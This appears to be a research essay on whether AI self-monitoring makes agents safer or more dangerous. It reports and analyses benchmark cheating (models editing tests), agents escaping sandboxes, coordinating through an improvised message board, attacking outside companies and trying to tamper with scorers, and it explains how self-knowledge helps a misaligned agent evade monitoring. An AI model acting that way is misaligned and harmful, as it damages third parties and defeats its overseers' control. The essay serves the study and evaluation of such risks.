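Suppose an agent earns $1 for each success and would succeed on half of the tasks it is offered. If a failure costs $0.10, the agent can attempt every task, and even perfect self-knowledge adds only $0.05 per task. If a failure costs $10, an agent without self-knowledge does best by attempting nothing, so perfect self-knowledge is worth $0.50 per task. Weak self-knowledge is useless in that case unless it lets the agent identify a few tasks on which it succeeds more than ten times for every failure.

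A more profitable agent does not necessarily do more harm. The overconfident agent accepts every task and completes all those it can do, which is half of those offered. The agent that accepts only 60% of the tasks it can do completes 30% of those offered. If the tasks were thefts, the overconfident agent would commit more of them. Better self-assessment makes an agent more dangerous only if failures would otherwise have used up its resources, led someone to stop it, or alerted people to its aims.

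The effect can be large when someone is monitoring the agent. Suppose the shop shuts the agent down after its first failed theft. If half its attempts succeed, it will complete one theft on average before it is shut down. At 60%, the success rate of the agent with weak self-knowledge, the average is 1.5. It rises to nine at a success rate of 90% and 99 at a rate of 99%, provided there are enough opportunities. Barkan and colleagues make a similar point about misuse. A failed step in a cyberattack can lead to detection, so an agent that can predict its failures would be more useful to an attacker.

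Watching for failed attempts therefore makes self-knowledge more valuable to an agent with bad aims. Suppose an agent has 100 opportunities to steal, half of them within its abilities. If nobody watches for failures, it can try all of them and succeed 50 times, even without self-knowledge. Watching is sensible because it limits such an agent to about one theft and never helps an agent with perfect self-knowledge. But the agent with perfect self-knowledge would succeed 50 times either way, so the shop would also need checks that detect successful thefts, such as comparing its accounts with its bank statements.

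To avoid detection, an agent would also need to know more than how well it can code. It might correctly predict that a transfer will go through but misjudge whether anyone will see it. The forecasts on coding tasks measure only how well an agent predicts whether it will succeed.

### Learning to accept less

In the resource model, Barkan and colleagues applied a rule to each AI model's forecasts, but in a later experiment they let the AI models make the decisions themselves. Each one worked through 512 sequences of nine contracts, earning $1 for a success and losing $1 for a failure. The sequences covered every possible order of doable and undoable tasks, so always accepting and always declining would both earn nothing on average. Before each decision, the model saw its earlier contracts, its submissions, the results and its total profit. The researchers instructed it to treat past failures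 as a sign of overconfidence.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became far more selective, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half, the share an agent with perfect self-knowledge would accept. Its profit rose, but its AUROC did not improve. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable with only slight gains in AUROC. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

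Sonnet 3.5 would not have earned anything by declining half the contracts at random, so it must already have been able to tell the tasks apart to some extent. It made no use of that ability while it accepted nearly every contract, and began to profit from it when it became choosier.

Overconfidence is a weak safeguard against an agent with bad aims. At least some models can partly correct for it after a handful of failures, and a person misusing a model could correct for it by requiring higher confidence before the model acts. Neither correction improves the model's discrimination, meaning its ability to tell tasks it will complete from tasks it will fail, and poor discrimination is the more lasting obstacle.

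The experiment probably made the choice easier than it would be in real work. Barkan and colleagues drew the doable tasks from 271 that all the original models had solved and the undoable ones from 193 that none had solved. Tasks near the limit of a model's ability are presumably harder to judge. The models also learned the result of each attempt immediately, whereas a contractor might not hear about a bug for months. But the researchers again switched off reasoning, and reasoning might have helped the models choose.

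Barkan and colleagues report that all the models' decisions were close to rational given their stated chances of success. For each level of earnings, they found the threshold that best separated the contracts a model accepted from those it declined, and nearly all its decisions fitted that threshold. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which models answered almost every question however large the penalty. But the models in this study wrote their forecast and decision in the same reply, which would tend to make the two agree, and the prompt told them to decline contracts when they weren't confident.

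The models also declined many contracts that they thought they had a better than even chance of completing. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion, but the models could equally have learned to distrust their own forecasts. The difference matters for danger because a risk-averse agent would pass up some harmful acts that it expected to gain from, while an agent that had learned to discount its forecasts would just be making better choices.

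The newest models in that experiment were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and research from 2026 gives mixed evidence about whether self-assessment has improved. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether agents could tell when a task exceeded their abilities without a tool. Reasoning models did better than versions without reasoning, by 9.3 points in the case of Gemini 3. *AwarenessBench* (2026) found that the 18 models it tested tended to lag behind people in metacognition, and that some metacognitive abilities did not improve in step with the models' overall scores.

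*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared how well frontier and smaller models predicted their own behaviour on four tests, including tests of sycophancy and cheating, and found no significant difference. Where frontier models did improve, they seemed to have become better at predicting how AI assistants behave in general. This is evidence against special self-knowledge, but it is less reassuring about danger, because an agent planning a theft could use a correct forecast of its own behaviour whatever the forecast was based on.

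### The case that it makes models safer

If an agent's aims are good, the main worry is accidents, and self-assessment should reduce them. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, argue that AI needs wisdom as well as intelligence, and that it is weakest in the metacognitive part of wisdom. Calibrated confidence would help a system focus on the most likely risks, an accurate model of itself would help it anticipate failures, and continual monitoring would help it recognise dangerous moments.

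Johnson and colleagues describe three functions of metacognition. In the payment example, the agent would check before editing anything that it had the information it needed, such as how the shop handles requests that time out. If its diagnosis conflicted with the programmer's, it would decide which to trust. It would also check whether the outcome was plausible, so that it didn't count a fix as a success if it stopped the double charges by blocking all payments.

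They also suggest a bias toward inaction, in which a system holds back if an action would be harmful by any one of several conflicting standards. To do this, the system has to know what the standards are and avoid being overconfident about which applies. The drawback is that customers keep paying twice while the agent waits. The bias makes the most sense for actions that are hard to reverse.

Experiments support part of this case. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) found that telling agents they could quit when a situation was risky or unclear made them substantially safer and only slightly less helpful. Since the instruction gave them no new information about their abilities, the agents presumably already had some sense of the risk but had not been acting on it.

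*Agentic Self-Awareness* tested agents on command-line tasks that looked feasible but could not properly be completed, for example because something they needed was missing. The agents recognised the obstacle in 84.4% of cases but stopped in the right way and for the right reason in only 40.6%. Changing the software around the model, without retraining it, raised a similar figure from 45.3% to 93.8%, though this gain is probably inflated because the researchers measured it on the same tasks they had used to choose the changes. Choosing changes only for how often the agent stopped could make it fail more of the feasible tasks. Choosing them for both stopping and solving improved both.

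There is less evidence that models catch their own harmful actions and tell anyone. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) placed models partway through a misaligned course of action and tested whether they continued. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing about 94% of the time, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. But most models pointed out what had already gone wrong less than 10% of the time, though Claude Opus 4.5 did so about 48% of the time. An agent that stops without reporting what it did prevents further damage, but the programmer doesn't know there is anything to undo.

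Self-monitoring may also explain little of the improvement in newer models. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided continuing more often than the larger Sonnet 4.5, and the paper attributes this to Haiku's more recent safety training. A model can refuse to continue because it has learned to avoid that kind of action, without noticing that it made a mistake.

### Self-monitoring and a model's values

A more ambitious argument is that metacognition could keep a model's behaviour consistent with its values. A person who feels like shouting at a colleague often stops to think and decides against it. Similarly, a coding agent about to delete a failing test could check whether doing so fits its instructions and most of its training, and decide not to. The same habit might help an agent that keeps a memory between jobs. If it wrote an odd new goal into its notes, a later check could stop that goal from gradually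 taking over its work.

Self-checks make a model act more consistently on whatever values it mostly has, but they cannot give it good values. A broadly honest agent that occasionally cheated would cheat less, but an agent with broadly bad aims would make fewer of the careless mistakes that might have revealed those aims.

Johnson and colleagues give some reason to hope that wiser AI would also have better aims, since people who reason wisely tend to be more cooperative and more concerned with the common good. But they acknowledge that most psychological accounts of wisdom already include concern for others, so the link is partly a matter of definition. Wisdom is also a much broader ability than the one forecasting tests measure. A fraudster can be excellent at judging which frauds will work without considering anyone else's point of view. Johnson and colleagues leave open whether someone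 could use wise AI for malicious purposes, and whether greater wisdom would increase or reduce that risk.

They concede that building wise AI would be riskier than halting AI progress altogether, but think it clearly better than continuing to advance capabilities without wisdom. They are reassured partly because they expect AI to remain a tool that people use, and not to act autonomously, in the medium term. That already looks doubtful, since agents can now finish some software tasks that would take a person a week.

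In *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) argue that capability and good governance need not compete. They think developers should judge a system partly by how well it regulates its own abilities. They also think a warning signal achieves little unless it leads to an action and reaches people who understand it, can respond and are accountable for what happens. If the coding agent reports that it is only 30% sure of its fix, but the shop releases every fix automatically, the warning has no effect on whether a faulty fix is released.

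Ji and colleagues answer several objections, including that metacognition makes AI sound too human and that it is slow and expensive, but they do not address a system that regulates itself well in pursuit of a bad aim. Their framework relies on limits that fit the setting, such as requirements for evidence and rules about authority. An agent with bad aims might treat those limits as obstacles and use its self-knowledge to judge when it could get around them.

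### Accidents, deliberate harm and capability

People who disagree about whether better self-assessment is good for safety may be worried about different harms. Suppose it cut the expected harm from accidents by 80% but doubled the expected harm from deliberate acts by misaligned models. Total expected harm would fall only if accidents had accounted for more than about 56% of it. Someone concerned mainly with faulty payments and deleted files would welcome the change, while someone who thinks most of the danger comes from a small chance of a deliberate takeover would oppose it, even if accidents were far more frequent.

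These numbers are invented, and the increase in deliberate harm would depend on the checks around the model. An agent gains much more from avoiding failure when the only defence is to wait for a clumsy attempt than when people can detect and reverse successful harmful acts. Better self-assessment could also reduce the danger, because if well-meaning agents made fewer mistakes, the remaining failures would stand out more and people might investigate them more carefully.

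The benefit from fewer accidents could also shrink as people trust agents more. If accidents per task fell by 80% but people gave agents ten times as many tasks, total accidents would double. People might also give more reliable agents access to more important systems, where each accident would do more damage.

Better metacognition could also raise the danger by bringing more powerful systems sooner, because catching mistakes lets an agent finish longer tasks, including tasks in AI research. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review that counts metacognition as one of four kinds of awareness, similarly calls such awareness a "double-edged sword" because it improves reasoning and safety but also raises concerns about deception and loss of control.

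Faster progress would be less worrying if the same skills helped people make AI safe. Researchers increasingly use models in safety research. A model that confidently gives plausible but wrong arguments, or agrees with what researchers already believe, could lead them to trust a method that doesn't work. A model that checked its assumptions and reported its uncertainty would be more useful. Nobody has shown whether this benefit would outweigh the time lost to faster progress. Either way, developers have a commercial reason to improve self-monitoring, because customers want agents that make fewer mistakes.

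## What models do when permitted methods fail

Suppose the coding agent correctly concludes that it can't fix the payment bug. It can report this or ask the programmer for help. It can also delete the failing test, or use a password it has found to log in to a server the programmer never mentioned. The last two are also changes of strategy, and if the agent's only aim is to make the test pass, it has no reason to treat them differently from reading another file. Strategy selection bears on loss of control because the agent's next method may be one that people have ruled out.

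How often an agent breaks the rules this way depends on how often its permitted methods fail, how often it detects the failure, and how often it then picks a forbidden method. If permitted methods fail on 20% of jobs, and the agent detects half of those failures and breaks the rules after 40% of the ones it detects, it will break the rules on 4% of jobs. If it learns to detect 90% of its failures and nothing else changes, the rate rises to 7.2%. If it also starts breaking the rules after only 5% of detected failures, the rate drops to 0.9%. Greater general ability should make failures rarer, and better self-monitoring should reveal more of them, but whether the agent then breaks the rules depends on its propensities.

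### Coding tasks with no honest solution

Researchers can make permitted methods fail every time by setting tasks that have no honest solution. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) did this by altering the tests in two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench. In the "one-off" version, they changed one expected result to contradict the written description of the task. In the "conflicting" version, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. Each version had 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 short programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

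The prompt told models to follow the description, to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to modify the tests. A model could pass only by violating the description or the instructions, so its pass rate was its cheating rate. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. OpenAI's o3 cheated on 49% of the conflicting tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 on about 50%. Models cheated less on the short problems, and GPT-5 did so on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

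More capable models generally cheated more, though Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. The link with capability may partly reflect skill, because attempts to cheat counted only if they worked. GPT-5, for example, once passed two contradictory checks by writing an object that counted as equal to any piece of text. A weaker model might have been just as inclined to cheat but unable to produce such a workaround.

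The wording of the prompt also affected how often models cheated. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt only instructed them to follow the description and not modify the tests. A stricter instruction to stop if a test was wrong reduced GPT-5's rate to 1% and o3's to 33%. On SWE-bench, a similar change lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

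But even with the strict prompt, the models had no real way to stop, because the scaffold kept reporting failed tests and prompting them to try again. When Zhong and colleagues let models end a SWE-bench task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Performance on the original, solvable tasks fell relatively little, so the models can't have been flagging everything. They could evidently recognise many of the impossible tasks, and had been cheating on some of them anyway.

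The option had much less effect on Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing the tests. This suggests that it too had detected the conflict but removed it rather than use the option. But the experiment can't rule out sincere confusion in every case. Opus 4.1 justified one wrong change as preserving compatibility with older code, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had invented the excuse or misunderstood the task.

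### The Hugging Face incident

*ImpossibleBench* tested models from 2025, and the most harm they could do was spoil a benchmark score. In July 2026, OpenAI's models responded to difficult tasks by breaking into another company's systems. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, which measures hacking ability by having an agent exploit a weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, or "flag". OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

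The agents got around both restrictions: they exchanged messages through shared software and reached the internet. Some then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and had gone to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal".

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and that some tried riskier methods as they put in more effort. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. A never-solved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. Agents on the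 hardest tasks probably also worked the longest, which gave them more time to find the board, so this difference doesn't prove that they turned to it because they had recognised that they were failing.

METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research independently investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports direct evidence that one agent, which started the July message board, had determined that its task couldn't be solved legitimately. The agent may well have been right. Within four hours, agents had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. About 1,200 agents used the board over the following days, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

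Much of the later activity happened because agents didn't realize that their cheating had already worked. Most already had the correct flag, but they had read that the scorer also checked how an agent obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not. According to OpenAI, many agents kept trying to exploit Hugging Face for days after finding the right answer, which did not improve their scores. Greenblatt found that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. They might have stopped sooner if they had known that the flag was enough.

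The goal also broadened over time. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might help the group. Others read the message board, judged the activity unethical and refused to take part. One internal research model accounted for most of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol for only about 5%, so much of this difference in behavior was probably between copies of the same model. A single score for that model's self-monitoring would not have predicted which copies joined in.

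OpenAI concluded that cheating, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and adopting other agents' goals had all contributed. It is expanding training that rewards models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It also found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the scaffold and instructions used in ChatGPT.

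OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that current capabilities make loss-of-control incidents possible. The incident would probably count as Deviation on Stix and colleagues' scale, because people contained it and the known damage was limited.

### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three earlier incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In each case, the model's goal was to find a flag hidden on another machine in a fictional scenario. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left it available. The prompt contained no limits on where the model could look.

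In two of the incidents, the model attacked outside systems after its first approach had failed. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its intended target before it found a real company with almost the same name and attacked that instead. An internal research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, so the model searched for a replacement and broke into unrelated systems.

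Claude Mythos 5 chose its harmful method much earlier. It decided to publish a malicious software package in a public repository, then spent most of the run overcoming obstacles to doing so. To register, it needed an email address, and it looked for a phone number to sign up for one. It couldn't find a free number or get money to pay for one, but it eventually found an email provider that didn't require one. It recovered from errors competently, but it should have dropped the plan.

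In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of a simulation. It revised that view in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), acknowledging that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now attributed their behaviour to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and "recklessness", in which it keeps pursuing a task even when that could cause harm.

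The evidence for bias in Mythos 5 is fairly strong. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment after only 1% of its actions. Anthropic then edited the record just before the point where the model committed to its plan, making the internet look more obviously real. The share of reruns in which the model said the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead about 45% of the time. This resembles the monitoring-action gap, although the ignored signal was about possible harm rather than the chance of success.

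Stronger interventions did change its behaviour. When a line in the record stated that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued with the original upload. A reminder to stay within the task's scope made it stop 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if the model had taken three turns since. An agent's recent actions can evidently influence it more than an instruction it has just followed.

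The research model also behaved much better when it was explicitly allowed to stop. Anthropic reran part of the incident with an added instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In reruns that started when the model discovered that its target was down, it gave up within four turns every time. In reruns that started later, when it was considering whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

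A fourth incident, which Anthropic found after the July report, shows what can happen when a model is unable to end a run. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It recognised that it could no longer complete the task and tried to abort, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run. Meanwhile, it found an outside organisation's machine, took it to be part of the exercise and broke in. The model had monitored its progress correctly and initially chosen the right response, but a fault in the scaffold kept the run going.

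### Newer models in similar situations

Anthropic followed its investigation with simulated tests that had no permitted solution. These were the closest 2026 equivalent to *ImpossibleBench*. One was a hacking exercise that models could solve only by going outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system. The other test gave models ordinary software and data tasks that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of their sandbox, the closed environment in which they run.

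| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is zero. Eight models are too few to measure it precisely, but how a model behaved in one situation was a poor guide to how it behaved in the other. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, yet it did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking runs.

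The rates in the hacking exercise are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every run with a severely harmful act, the model also correctly stated that at least part of the situation was fake. But Mythos 5 has acted similarly outside a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately enabled internet access.

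A third simulation provides the best evidence that propensity can vary separately from capability. Anthropic recreated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack with easy exploits, to test willingness more than skill. None of the eight models in the table attacked. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained in environments that encouraged cheating attacked in 38% of runs. The two versions of Opus 4.8 presumably had similar general ability, so the difference probably came from what this training had taught the model to do.

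The difference between Mythos 5 and its successor, Mythos 5.1, also looks like a difference in propensity. The share of runs in which the model tried to leave the sandbox fell from 59% to zero. No model could have finished these tasks by permitted means, however capable it was, so the drop can't be due to Mythos 5.1 finishing more of them that way.

Changes in training are a more plausible cause. Anthropic had not confirmed the cause, but it suspected that models learn to cross boundaries by cheating in flawed training environments, and it believed that removing those environments had helped its newer models. Removing them could make a model better behaved without making it better at detecting that it is stuck.

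The models may also have behaved differently because they suspected a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a measure based on models' internal activity. By this measure, Mythos 5.2, released in November, appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a choice in 43% of the conversations in Anthropic's behavioural audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour, as cheema points out. A model that suspects a test might follow the rules more carefully, or it might break them, as Mythos 5 did on the grounds that nothing was real.

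A low rate in a test does not rule out the behavior elsewhere. In its September system card, Anthropic disclosed that an outside partner had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in a real sandbox to read files outside it, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other mild cases, with minimal real-world impact, in which Claude worked around a data restriction or used link-shortening services to get past a tool's limits.

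### The missing measurement

The agents in these cases often persisted and switched methods, but none of the tests measured self-monitoring separately. To measure it, the researchers would have needed to record each agent's estimate of its chance of success before it broke a rule, and compare agents with similar capability and propensities. Without that comparison, an agent's high rate of rule-breaking could come from detecting more failures or from responding worse to the same number of them.

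The individual cases are also mixed. GPT-5 recognised impossible coding tasks and usually flagged them when it could. The early Opus 4.6 recognised that it was stuck and tried to quit. The agent that started the message board also recognised that it was stuck, but it looked for a way to cheat. Other agents kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly thought they had not yet succeeded. Accurate self-monitoring came before some of the best behaviour and some of the worst, so these incidents can't show that it predicts risk beyond what capability and propensity already predict.

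These incidents do suggest that the effect of self-knowledge depends on whether an agent can give up a task without penalty. In Barkan and colleagues' resource-acquisition model, self-knowledge helps an agent that already wants to gain resources. But most of the agents in these incidents sought credentials and access only because they were trying to finish a task. Such an agent has less reason to seek them if it can recognise that permitted methods will fail and stop without penalty. If it is rewarded only for finishing, recognising this gives it a reason to look for a forbidden method sooner.

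## How dangerous-capability evaluations could measure it

Testers would have to measure self-monitoring and rule-breaking in the same runs, after making the agent's first method fail in a way they control, to find out whether self-monitoring predicts rule-breaking. Such a test is fairly easy to design, but developers have little obligation to run one because the main laws and company frameworks cover self-monitoring mostly by implication.

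### What laws and company frameworks cover

The clearest mention of strategy selection and self-monitoring is in the 2025 AI Capability Indicators from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The indicators rate AI systems on nine scales, one of which is "metacognition and critical thinking". But they only describe progress, and no company has to delay a release because of a rating.

Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess several severe risks, including loss of control, which the Code defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the law behind the Code on 2 August 2026 and sent companies its first formal requests for information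 on 24 August.

The Code lists 14 capabilities that could be sources of severe risk. It names neither self-monitoring nor strategy selection, but three entries come close. "Self-reasoning" includes a model's ability to reason about itself, which would cover judging its own chance of success. The entry may be meant to cover situational awareness, since the Code also gives the example of a model knowing whether it is in a test. The entries on long-horizon strategising and on adaptively learning new tasks both seem to require strategy selection. The list is explicitly non-exhaustive, so a company could already add self-monitoring to its own assessment.

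OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also has five Research Categories, which OpenAI studies but has not set thresholds for. Neither list includes self-monitoring. The nearest entry is Long-range Autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. An agent could hardly do that without recovering from some failures.

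OpenAI still uses these thresholds. Its *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, says Astra is the first model the company has placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. But the categories may soon change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version of the framework was coming. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

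Some companies have also promised to assess capabilities that could help a model "undermine human control", a phrase Stix and colleagues quote from Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework assesses this mainly through situational awareness and stealth. Stealth implies some self-assessment, since a model has to judge whether it can do something unnoticed. Anthropic's 2025 threshold for fully automating an entry-level researcher's job implies it too, because a researcher needs to recognise when an experiment has failed. The International AI Safety Report 2026 discusses loss of control in terms of broader abilities, such as operating autonomously.

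### Blocking the obvious route

Upreti and colleagues propose a general method for diagnosing agents, in which testers keep a task the same, make one controlled change, and compare the agent's behaviour with and without it. They expect that agents with equal overall scores can have different profiles, and that the differences will predict which failures occur in real use, but they leave testing this to future work.

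To apply the method to the payment bug, testers would prepare two versions of the shop's code that produce the same customer complaint and the same failing test. In the open version, the fault is in the payment function, where most programmers would look first. In the blocked version, the fault is in the code that resends requests after a time-out, and no permitted edit to the payment function will help. In both versions, the model could also take a shortcut that the instructions forbid, such as editing the test.

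The test would then go as follows:

1. Give the agent both versions of many tasks, in separate runs. Choose tasks that it usually solves when the obvious method works, so that a failure on the blocked version is unlikely to be due to a general lack of skill.
2. Run the blocked version again with a hint that names a permitted method that works. An agent that fails even with the hint may not be able to use that method, in which case its failure to choose it reveals little about strategy selection.
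3. Before the agent starts, and every few steps after that, copy the run and ask the copy how likely its current method is to work and how likely its best permitted alternative is to work. Then discard the copy, so that the question can't prompt the original agent to reconsider.
4. Record when the first evidence of the block appears, and count the steps until the agent rates an alternative above its current method. This is the time to notice.
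5. Record whether the agent switches methods, whether it then solves the task, and whether the instructions permitted the new method.

The agent has to give two estimates because staying with a poor method is sensible if the best alternative is worse.

Deciding what counts as a switch takes some judgement. Another edit to the payment function based on the same diagnosis is a repeat, even if the agent calls it a new approach. Graders should decide without knowing whether the run succeeded, or they may be tempted to see a switch in every success.

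The open version also shows how often an agent abandons a method that would have worked. Testers could add a few tasks with no permitted solution, as *ImpossibleBench* does. The right response to these tasks is to stop and report the problem. Upreti and colleagues also suggest inserting different kinds of error into the results of an agent's tools. An agent should correct a mistyped command and continue, but it should look for another tool if it learns that the current one can't do the job.

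### Two agents with the same score

Suppose testers give two agents, X and Y, 100 tasks in each version. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Result | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Open tasks solved | 90 | 70 |
| Blocked tasks solved | 30 | 50 |
| All tasks solved, out of 200 | 120 | 120 |
| Blocked tasks where it noticed the problem | 80 | 90 |
| Open tasks where it wrongly saw a problem | 5 | 20 |
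| Median steps to notice | 12 | 4 |
| Blocked tasks where it switched methods | 40 | 80 |
| Blocked tasks where it switched to a forbidden method | 4 | 30 |
| Blocked tasks solved by a permitted method | 27 | 26 |
| Blocked tasks solved by a forbidden method | 3 | 24 |
| Blocked tasks solved with the hint | 80 | 55 |

Both agents solve 60% of the tasks, but they fail for different reasons. Agent X has the skill to solve most of the blocked tasks, because it solves 80 of them with the hint. It also notices the problem in 80 of them, but in half of those it continues with a method it rates below an alternative, which is a monitoring-action gap.

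Agents X and Y recover about equally well by permitted methods. Y solves 50 blocked tasks to X's 30, but nearly half of Y's successes come from breaking the rules. Y also notices more of the real problems, and sooner, but its monitoring isn't clearly better, because it sees problems in 20 open tasks where its method would have worked.

The results also show why Y turns to forbidden methods in 30 blocked tasks and X in only 4. Y notices the problem slightly more often, which explains a small part of the difference. The main reason is that Y breaks the rules in a third of the cases where it notices the problem, while X does so in a twentieth. Propensity therefore matters far more than self-monitoring in this example. The reverse could be true of real agents, and the test would show that too.

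With 100 tasks, the 20-point gap between X and Y on the blocked version has a margin of error of about 13 points. With only 20 tasks, the margin would be about 30 points, and testers couldn't be confident that the agents differed at all. A useful version therefore needs many separate tasks, and repeating the same few is a poor substitute. Upreti and colleagues argue that their method takes a small multiple of the resources needed for an ordinary evaluation, because testers can reuse tasks from existing benchmarks. Designing a good block for each task would probably still take a lot of work.

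### Running the test with better software

Agent X's weakness might disappear with a simple scaffold. Suppose the scaffold makes the agent switch to another permitted method after three failures with the same one, and ends the run when the budget is gone. X might then solve 65 blocked tasks, all by permitted methods, while Y might solve 45 by permitted methods and 5 by forbidden ones. If the open results stayed the same, X would solve 155 of the 200 tasks and Y would still solve 120, so the two agents would no longer look equally capable even though neither model had changed.

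Testers should therefore run the agents both with and without such a scaffold. The result without it shows how well the model regulates itself, and the result with it shows how much ability an outsider could bring out with a little programming. A weakness that someone can remove in an afternoon offers very little protection against misuse. In *MIRROR*, an external router greatly reduced confident failures without altering the models.

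The EU Code already requires companies that sign it to use elicitation at least as good as that of the people who might misuse the model, and to test the model under the conditions in which they expect people to use it, including the scaffold. These requirements can call for different set-ups. A criminal might build a scaffold that never lets the agent give up, while an ordinary customer's software might stop it after a few failures. A test of what the model could do for the criminal would need the persistent scaffold, and a test of how often it breaks rules in normal use would need the customer's software.

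The way testers count attempts can also hide poor self-monitoring. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight AI companies reported about their elicitation with the Code's requirements. It notes that some tests involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks used "pass@5", which means a model passes if any of its five attempts is right. A model with a 30% chance on each attempt would pass 83% of the time if the attempts were independent.

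Pass@5 shows what a model can do when someone or something else picks out the right answer from its five answers. In a cyberattack, the target's response may identify the right one, because a login either works or doesn't. A person following laboratory instructions might have no quick way to tell a right answer from four plausible wrong ones. How much the model helps then depends heavily on whether it can identify the right answer itself. Testers could measure this ability by reporting pass@5 alongside the model's success rate when it has to choose one of its five answers.

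### Models that suspect a test

A task with a blocked route and a convenient forbidden shortcut may look contrived, and a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If models were that suspicious of this task, only about four runs in every hundred would be free of suspicion, so testers would learn little from comparing them with the rest.

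A model that suspects it is being tested can pretend not to notice a problem, so a low recovery rate may not reflect its ability. A high rate is still good evidence of ability, because a model can't fake a permitted solution that works. Suspicion can also make a model more or less careful about the rules, so the rate of forbidden switching is less reliable whether it is high or low.

Testers could make the tasks more realistic by copying obstacles from records of real work, such as expired passwords and missing packages. They could also look for similar obstacles in the records themselves. Upreti and colleagues recommend this kind of observation because it captures rare failures that tests miss, but it isolates causes less well than an experiment does. For example, an agent that switches strategies more often in real use may have met harder problems there.

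### Using the results

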